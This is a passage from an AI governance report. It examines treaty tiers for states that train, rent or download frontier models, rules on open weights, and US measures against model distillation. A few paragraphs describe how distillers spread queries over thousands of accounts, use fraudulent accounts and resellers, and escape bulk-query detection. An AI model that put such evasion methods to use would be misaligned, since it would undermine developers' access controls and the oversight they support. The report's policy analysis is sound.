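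A treaty could also make developers wait before publishing weights, so that defenders can use the model first. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, a closed model that it gave to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A delay is less useful when a defence takes years to prepare. Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take several years even in the best case.

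A stricter treaty could ban publishing weights above a set capability level, while still letting developers build stronger models and sell access to them. The table compares such a ceiling with a six-month delay, starting from the earlier example of a frontier at 160 and a public baseline at 152. It assumes that both would otherwise rise by one ECI point a month, roughly the frontier's pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

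| Rule | Frontier after a year | Public baseline after a year | State A's distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 172 | 164 | 8 |
| Six-month delay | 172 | 158 | 14 |
| Ceiling at 155 | 172 | 155 | 17 |

The delay sets State A back six points once, whereas the ceiling would leave it another 12 points behind every year. But the ceiling would matter less as training became cheaper, because more states could train a model above 155 themselves.

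None of these rules can recall a file that is already public. A treaty could require Hugging Face and other hosting sites to delete a model, which would make it harder for new users to find. But State A could still run its copy offline, and anyone with a copy can make more. If a test missed a danger, the treaty body could only warn other states and help them prepare. Kimi K3 and every other model published before the treaty would also stay in circulation.

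The closest thing to a recall would be a control built into the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that the most capable models run only in deployments that the hardware can verify, and that chips lose some functions if they fail to check in with an oversight body. This would mostly require new chips, so State A's H100s could keep running K3 for years. A model that runs only on approved machines would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

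### The 2026 debate over a ban

In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Four days after the first reports, 25 companies, including Nvidia and Meta, published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they opposed a prohibition. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in an open model. They added that closed models can be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

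Anthropic replied a few days later that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals or the Chinese army. It agreed with much of the letter, including that open models help competition and give customers more control. It mainly disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted testers to examine this for each model before release.

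Commercial interests explain some of these positions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models that only they can provide, while Nvidia benefits from any model that increases demand for chips. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. But OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access, had both signed by 3 August, when the list had more than 270 names.

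The Firefox example supports part of each side's case. Access to a strong model clearly helped the defenders, but they got that access without anyone publishing the weights. An advantage of open weights is that a security team in a small country doesn't need a company to select it as a partner.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April, argues that restrictions may push users towards informal copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where regulators can see less. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade bans, but they concern chips and workplace rules, not published weights. The argument is stronger against cutting off paid services than against restricting weights, because a company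 can monitor use of its service, while regulators already see little of what people do with a downloaded model.

The paper's other argument, that no single country can contain open weights, is harder to answer. American legislators have also been trying to increase the supply of these weights. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

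### Controls on paid access

A company that sells access can act after release, because every request goes through servers it controls or can set terms for. It can start by checking who its customers are, where they are and who owns them. Resellers got around Anthropic's ban on customers in China, so these checks would have to cover resellers too.

State C would need a different check, because it rents chips rather than access to a model. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill supported by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), would make American cloud companies verify their customers' identities and restrict access for those affiliated with China. The identity checks would create a record that a treaty body could use, even if State C had no such affiliation.

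Companies can also look for bulk querying, though the volume from a single account may reveal little. If the dataset DeepSeek used to teach its six smaller models were spread evenly over the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report, each account would have only 34 questions and about 180,000 tokens. An agent can use more tokens than that on one long task. Companies therefore have to look for links between accounts, such as similar prompts or shared payment details, but a university that tests a model with thousands of similar questions could look much the same.

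Hiding a model's reasoning gives a distiller less to learn from, but it also makes the teacher model harder to identify afterwards. Keeping the reasoning hidden may also help the developer legally. Sokhansanj thinks ordinary answers are unlikely to count as trade secrets, since any customer can get them, but that the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full non-public reasoning.

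Finally, companies can warn one another about suspicious accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but are unsure how much American competition law allows. In 2014 the US government issued guidance that competition law should not stop companies from sharing cybersecurity information, and Congress added an exemption the following year. A similar exemption for sharing information about distillation would help, but a customer wrongly flagged by one company might then lose access to every company's models.

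### NSTM-4 and the Model Theft Act

On 23 April 2026 the White House issued NSTM-4, a memorandum that accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It commits the administration to sharing information with American developers, helping them coordinate their defences and exploring ways to hold the distillers accountable. The memorandum itself imposes no penalties. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

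According to CyberScoop, a later advisory from the FBI and two other American security agencies describes distillation as the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy. That claim goes further than the public evidence. Just Security's analysis, which supports sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese developer.

A U.S. House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), would go further than the memorandum. It would require the government to identify foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" and publish a list of them. The Commerce Department could restrict exports to them, and the president could freeze their American assets.

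As introduced, the bill defines an attack as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The extraction must also involve evading access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms of service that specifically prohibit such training. Investigators could infer the purpose from the pattern and timing of the queries.

These rules apply beyond China. The bill would cover State B's engineers if they had trained their model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms, even if State B were an American ally. It would not cover their use of DeepSeek-R1, because it protects only closed models with American owners.

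Critics object most to the clause on terms of service. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, points out that these terms are private contracts, which differ between companies, change often and may prohibit harmless conduct. She wants the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to explicitly protect academic research and security testing. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each organisation it lists. Sokhansanj adds that breaking terms of service does not generally, on its own, violate the main American law against hacking. Distillation is common among American companies too, and Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

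Supporters can point out that the bill excludes training that follows the owner's terms or has the owner's permission, and that it states that authorised training is a legitimate research method. According to Just Security's analysis, the president would not have to impose sanctions, which leaves room to negotiate. FDD Action says the bill closes a loophole that lets Chinese companies distil American models instead of training their own on chips they cannot legally buy.

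This answers only part of the criticism. Sanctions aimed at foreigners pose little risk to American researchers, but a foreign university would depend on a company's permission and on the government choosing not to sanction it. Maldonado's narrower definition would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described, which used fraudulent accounts on a large scale. Supporters would therefore lose little by accepting it, and Maldonado wants Congress to make these changes and then pass the bill.

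The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 in April. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying it out would cost $35 million by 2031. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

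A newer bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, relies on voluntary standards. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a federal standards agency would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. Members of a treaty would have to agree on the same distinction.

### Turning these controls into treaty duties

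A single supplier outside the treaty could defeat most of the rules on open weights. Suppose a developer outside the treaty always has models two points weaker than the best open models would have been without any rule. After a year it publishes a model that scores 162. State A downloads it and is 10 points behind the frontier, only two points further than it would have been without the treaty, whether the members agreed on a six-month delay or a ceiling at 155. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global, including China, to work, and thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

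Paid access is somewhat easier to control than published weights, because a supplier needs enough chips to serve its customers. A small country could shelter a developer that publishes weights, but it could not easily serve a million agents. Access controls still fail once a distilled model is public. If a company obtains Claude's answers through false accounts and publishes a model trained on them, other states can learn from that model without contacting Anthropic.

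Stricter rules would also make access to foreign models less secure for states without chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its non-nuclear members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and an AI treaty might need a similar promise to attract states that cannot train their own models. A ceiling on open weights would make that promise depend on paid services, which a supplier can withdraw.

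Access to a foreign model can end suddenly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of its most advanced models (The Independent, *Cyber security experts warn White House of 'dangerous' Anthropic ban*, 2026). Security experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, protested that the order was hampering efforts to protect the internet from attacks. A foreign government that had built its cyber defence around those models would have had to find a replacement at once.

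Suppliers would also gain power over which states advance in AI. In *2028*, Anthropic argues for restricting Chinese companies' access to American models and chips so that the United States and its allies can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also wants other countries to adopt American AI, partly to deny Chinese suppliers a foothold. Whatever the merits of this as American policy, a treaty that let suppliers choose their customers would allow them to hold back competitors in the name of safety.

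A treaty could limit this power by requiring suppliers to give notice and reasons before they cut off a state, and by letting the state appeal to the treaty body. It could also guarantee continued access for hospitals and security teams. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that regional organisations, such as the African Union, check compliance and handle disputes, so that richer states do not make every decision. These safeguards would help in ordinary commercial disputes, but a government that believed its security was at stake might ignore them.

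State D would be the least affected, because it trains its own models. Governments that no longer trusted foreign suppliers might also build their own clusters, so a treaty that regulated suppliers would still need a way to detect new training runs.

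## Six tier rules applied to the four states

A treaty could turn these indicators into tiers in at least six ways. To compare them, suppose the treaty sets an illustrative compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP for training on a state's own territory and an illustrative capability threshold 10 ECI points below the frontier. As before, the frontier is at 160 and the public baseline at 152, so the capability threshold is 150. A state is assessed on the best model its government runs, even if it could download a better one.

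| Rule | A state enters the stricter tier if | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | it trains with more than 10^25 FLOP at home | no | no | no | yes |
| 2. Capability | its model is within 10 points of the frontier | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3. Increment | its model is better than the public baseline | no | no | yes | no |
| 4. Both lines | it crosses the training line and the capability line | no | no | no | no |
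| 5. Either line | it crosses at least one of them | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6. Separate duties | (each line triggers its own duties) | use | none | use | development |

### The verdicts

The training rule catches only State D. Watching D makes sense if the treaty is meant to give early warning of new frontier developers, but D's model scores 7 points lower than one its government could download. If training methods become three to six times more efficient each year, D could train an equally good model a year later with 5×10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, which would not exceed the rule's threshold. Efficient developers can already stay below it. For example, a country whose only developer had made DeepSeek-V3.2, which took about 4×10^24 FLOP, would have remained in the lower tier.

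The capability rule puts States A and C in the stricter tier, along with every other government that runs Kimi K3. State A is two points above the threshold. If the frontier keeps rising by about a point a month, A will leave the tier in just over two months unless it downloads a better open model. State D stays out because its government uses its own weaker model. Switching to K3 would put D in the stricter tier the same day, which gives its officials a reason to keep the weaker model.

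The increment rule covers State C, the only one of the four with a model that others cannot get. This is the most useful result if inspectors have time for only one visit. But public models would match C's model in about three months, and the rule does not cover State D until D's models are better than public ones, by which time D may have a much larger cluster.

A rule that requires a state to cross both lines catches none of the four. State A has a strong model but did no training, State D did the training but did not get a strong model, and State C trained in another country. The rule would still apply to the United States, which clearly meets both conditions, and probably to China. It would suit a treaty meant to place heavy duties on a few leading developers with very few false alarms. It cannot catch a state that relies entirely on inherited compute, however good its model is.

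If crossing either line is enough to put a state in the upper tier, A, C and D all belong there. Any government can cross the capability line by downloading a model, so the lower tier would mostly contain states that had chosen not to use a good one. Inspectors could be responsible for most of the UN's 193 members, with no guidance on which to inspect first.

Separate duties avoid forcing both kinds of state into one tier. A government that crosses the capability line would have duties on use and security. It would protect the model's servers, report serious incidents, require human approval for dangerous uses such as cyber operations, and tell the treaty body which agencies run the model. A state that crosses the training line would have duties on development, such as declaring each large run in advance and letting inspectors into the data centre. State A would therefore not face inspections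 designed for training clusters, and State D would not have to explain how its ministries use a mediocre model.

The main drawback is that the treaty body would have to run two systems and settle two kinds of dispute. Every government that downloads K3 would still have the duties on use. This is tolerable if those duties are light for small users. State A, for example, could file an annual declaration, while a state with thousands of chips could expect visits.

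### Rented compute and single fields

Two definitions matter almost as much as the choice of rule. So far, State C's training has counted toward the country where the chips are. If it counts toward the customer instead, State C has used 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the limit. The general index also does not show State B's strength in mathematics. The last column of the table assumes that the treaty also applies the 10-point line to mathematics, and that State B's model is 9 points below the frontier there.

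| Rule | Original verdict | Rented compute counts for the customer | Mathematics is tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | D | C and D | D |
| Capability | A and C | A and C | A, B and C |
| Increment | C | C | C |
| Both lines | none | C | none |
| Either line | A, C and D | A, C and D | all four |
| Separate duties | A and C: use; D: development | C also has development duties | B also has use duties |

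Counting rented compute as the customer's most affects the rule that requires a state to cross both lines, which now covers the state with the best model. Under separate duties, State C has both sets of duties. That seems right, because it has a strong model and has shown that it can improve one.

The case for catching State B is weaker. Mathematical skill does little harm by itself, so a treaty would have more reason to test cyber and biological skills separately. The increment rule also doesn't count State B's mathematical skill, because the teacher model is public and better at mathematics than State B's model.

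A treaty could go further and count inherited compute. If the earlier guess about K3's training is right, State A's total would then be 1.9×10^25 FLOP. The training rule would cover A, C and D, the same three states as the either-line rule, and would no longer distinguish states that develop models from states that download them.

### Whether origin should matter

The capability rule treats a downloaded model like a home-made one, while the training rule depends on who did the work. Which is fairer depends on what tiers are for. The argument for ignoring a model's origin starts from danger:

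1. Tiers exist to limit the harm that states could do with AI.
2. That harm depends on what a state's model can do and how many copies the state can run.
3. Two states with the same model and the same chips could therefore do the same harm, however each of them got the model.
4. So they should have the same duties.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty takes a similar view of weapons, since its ban covers states that "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them.

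The second premise does not account for future models, and State D is better placed than State A to build a stronger one. But a treaty can measure the ability to train more directly by looking at a state's chips and engineers than by looking at whether it has already trained a model. A state that dismissed its engineers after one training run still has a home-made model but is unlikely to train another. A state that downloads K3 while building a cluster of 10,000 chips deserves more attention, even though it has not yet trained anything.

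A good objection to heavier duties meant to keep K3 out of State A's hands is that the model would remain on the internet and a hundred other governments could run it. The objection does not apply to duties on security and use, because a badly protected server in State A is dangerous no matter who trained the model on it.

The argument for considering origin treats tiers as a way to share costs:

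1. A treaty has costs, including inspections, its budget and the research that states give up.
2. States that did more to create the risk should bear more of these costs.
3. A state that only downloads a model has done very little to create the risk.
4. So it should bear less of the cost than the state whose developers made the model.

The UN climate convention uses a related idea when it places more obligations on a listed group of industrialised countries. The example states also differ greatly in resources. State A's chips cost about $2 million, while State D's cluster would cost more than $300 million at the same price per chip. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies something close to this principle to its budget, which only the members of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would fund.

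A critic could reply that State A also benefits, since it gets a model that cost somebody else a great deal of money, and people who benefit from a risky activity often have to contribute to its safety. The third premise is also less convincing when many states download the same file, because each adds users, servers and opportunities for theft or misuse. These points justify some contribution from State A, but hardly the same one as from the country where developers decided to train and publish the model.

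The more serious objection is practical: governments might lie about a model's origin. If downloaded models carried lighter duties, State D could claim that its model was a version of K3. Inspectors could probably disprove that by comparing the weights. They would have more trouble disproving a state's false claim that it had trained its model without a teacher model. South Korea's contest shows that a government may reward independence rather than penalise it, so there can be an incentive to hide a model's foreign origin as well as to invent one.

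Both arguments are sound, but for different duties. A model's origin doesn't affect whether a ministry should secure its servers, but it does affect who should pay for inspections and who should let inspectors into training clusters. Drafters can follow both arguments if the treaty separates these duties, but they have to decide which purpose matters more if it has a single stricter tier.

### Releasing weights to burden rivals

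Governments would also adapt to the rules. A state in the stricter tier might encourage its best developer to publish a model 5 points below the frontier. Under the capability and either-line rules, rival governments would then have to accept heavier duties or go without a model that everyone else could use. The first state would already have those duties, so it would lose little, though its developer would give up some sales.

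The training rule and the both-lines rule resist this tactic because a download adds no FLOP. The increment rule also resists it, because a better public model lowers every rival's increment. With separate duties, the release could add only duties on use. Moonshot's ordinary releases would affect other states in the same way without hostile intent, so a repair should not require proof of motive.

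A notice period between crossing the line and entering the tier would help. Scher and colleagues give members 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them, so four months would be reasonable for a state taking on similar duties. The notice period would also smooth out short fluctuations, such as the 47 days in early 2026 when states relying on downloads would have dropped below a line 8 points from the frontier.

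A downloaded model can be ready within the hour, so a state could use it for four months before the new duties began. All parties should therefore have basic duties, such as securing their AI servers, from the start.

The treaty body could also review each case before a state graduates, to check whether the state had trained, rented or bought anything or had only downloaded what everyone else could. The review could be quick. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a state accused of breaking the rules to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. It also lets the head of its technical body change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. A tiered treaty could use the same procedure to place a state in the stricter tier provisionally if its new model looked dangerous.

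### Releasing weights to escape a tier

Under the increment rule, a treaty should demote State C when the public baseline overtakes its model. But State C could speed up its demotion by publishing its model, or an ally could do so by publishing an equally good one.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses a similar problem with the conditions for relaxing a limit on training. Companies with money at stake would work to meet such a condition whether or not the risk had fallen, so a good condition should track the real risk accurately even when somebody is trying to manipulate it. It should also leave states enough sovereignty, be easy to verify and preferably have a precedent. Finke ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second.

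Verifiability should probably count for more in decisions about demotion. Comparing State C's score with the public baseline is simple but easy to manipulate. Assessing whether C has become less dangerous is more accurate, but governments could argue about the answer for months, and the baseline may change several times a year. As a compromise, the score could trigger demotion automatically after a minimum period in the tier, and the treaty body could delay it if a release looked like an attempt to escape the tier. State C's development duties should continue for as long as it keeps the staff and chip access it used to improve K3.

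### Moving training abroad

State C has already moved its training abroad, and State D could do the same with its next run. If computation is attributed to the state where the chips are located, training abroad defeats both the training rule and the rule that requires both lines. The capability and increment rules can still apply to the finished model, but only after training has ended and only if testers have access to it.

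The best fix is to count rented training as the customer's own and have the cloud company report it. Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already include reporting on how much computing power is used. Scholefield and colleagues want cloud companies to tell a designated authority how much each customer uses, and Belfield (2024) builds on an American requirement that companies report large computing jobs for foreign customers in their data centres.

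State C could respond by splitting its run among three hosts, each handling only about 6.7×10^24 FLOP. The treaty body would have to add up all the training done on the same weights. A host outside the treaty might report nothing, although few such hosts would have 10,000 suitable chips if members refused to sell to them.

### Buying access through a private firm

A government can also use a model that someone else runs. State A's ministries could switch off their servers and buy access to K3 from a local company that runs it, or to a closed frontier model from an American company. On a literal reading, state bodies would then run no model, so none of the six rules would apply to State A.

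The treaty could avoid this by counting any model that state bodies use under contract, whoever owns the servers, and by requiring governments to declare such contracts. The draft by Scher and colleagues already makes states responsible for training by private companies.

However, counting paid access would make the increment rule far too broad. A ministry that subscribed to the best closed model would be 8 points above the public baseline, twice as far as State C. A few subscriptions could put almost any government in the stricter tier. Suppliers can monitor and cancel subscriptions, so the floor of duties may be enough for ordinary office use. Reviewers could look for exceptions, such as a contract that gives an army its own copy of the weights or access without the usual safeguards.

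### Staying outside the treaty

State A can download K3 whether or not it joins the treaty. Under the capability rule or the either-line rule, joining would bring duties it could otherwise avoid, which gives it a reason to stay out. The training, increment and both-lines rules do not cause this problem, because a download never moves State A into a stricter tier. With separate duties, State A's incentive to stay out depends largely on how demanding the duties on use are.

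Treaty members could penalise states that stay outside. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. State A could keep using the 64 chips it owns, but they typically last only a few years. Members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using models over the internet. The draft allows military action as a last resort, but only to prevent superintelligence, which State A is not trying to build. Scholefield and colleagues describe a milder proposal by Trager and others, in which an international organisation certifies states and members restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research that found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement.

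Rules on leaving affect the decision to join. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. A state outside the agreement might buy enough chips to train at the agreed limit, and Finke thinks members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues want to prevent such a race, so they require 12 months' notice and make the departing state give up or destroy its larger clusters.

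The longer withdrawal period would probably deter State A from joining, since it could lose the cluster it uses for K3. But a short one would let a state leave just before it moved to a higher tier. A tiered treaty could allow withdrawal after four months while applying any duties already triggered until the last day. It should also keep duties for states that only download models close to the minimum for all parties. State A would then give up little by joining, and access to new chips might be enough to persuade it.

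### What the proposals offer states without frontier developers

Most published drafts treat states without frontier developers as buyers of chips or recipients of benefits. They focus less on the possibility that such a state already has a near-frontier model.

Scher and colleagues apply the same training limits to every member. A state without its own AI companies could keep running existing models and would normally get permission to buy chips, in return for monitoring of its larger clusters. It would pay nothing towards the regular budget but would have little influence. The Executive Council could amend the treaty by consensus among its own members and would not have to adopt amendments that other states recommended.

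Belfield proposes an agency that would monitor safety, promote research and share the benefits of AI. To import advanced chips, a state would need a certified system for regulating frontier AI, even if it had no frontier developer to regulate. Scholefield and colleagues report proposals for regional AI safety institutes to help states that lack the expertise to audit models. They also point out that sharing AI technology could appeal to leading states because their companies would gain customers.

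*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, by Miotti and Wasil, proposes banning everyone from developing AI with more than an agreed amount of computation. Members would also work towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally. In an online discussion of the proposal, one reader wondered whether that promise would make certain countries less likely to agree.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* gives the most attention to poorer states. It proposes funding pilot projects in health, farming and education that would use chips with built-in safeguards. Small countries could also share technical staff and equipment through consortia modelled on the regional bodies that distribute internet addresses. Large training runs would trigger closer scrutiny, as would credible reports that someone was using a model in breach of the rules. Such reports could lead to closer scrutiny of State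 A.

Existing law offers little to build on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the abandoned American Framework on AI diffusion sorted countries into tiers and capped computing power for some, but it controlled what American companies could export and gave the other countries no say. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in 2024. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it covers AI systems in general and creates no duties specific to general-purpose models. Eight of the jurisdictions in that study had negotiated or signed it without taking on any such duty. South Africa had no relevant provisions of its own and withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

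### Which rules have a proponent

No published draft uses any of the six rules to move states between tiers, but several apply similar tests to models, as the table shows. The proposal from PauseAI, a campaign group, comes closest to the either-line rule. Scholefield and colleagues review this proposal, whose threshold includes training above 10^25 FLOP and models likely to be more capable than GPT-4, though PauseAI concedes that capabilities are hard to predict.

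| Rule | Closest published proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Miotti and Wasil; Scher and colleagues; most other drafts | limits each training run, whichever state it is in |
| Capability | none | Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but use compute because nobody can reliably predict it before training |
| Increment | none among treaties; the American Framework compared closed models with open ones | compared training operations and applied to exporters |
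| Both lines | none | |
| Either line | PauseAI | applies to models |
| Separate duties | none | Scher and colleagues have separate rules for clusters and training, but neither depends on capability |

Only the training rule has clear support from named authors, who support it as a limit on developers, not as a way to sort states that download finished models.
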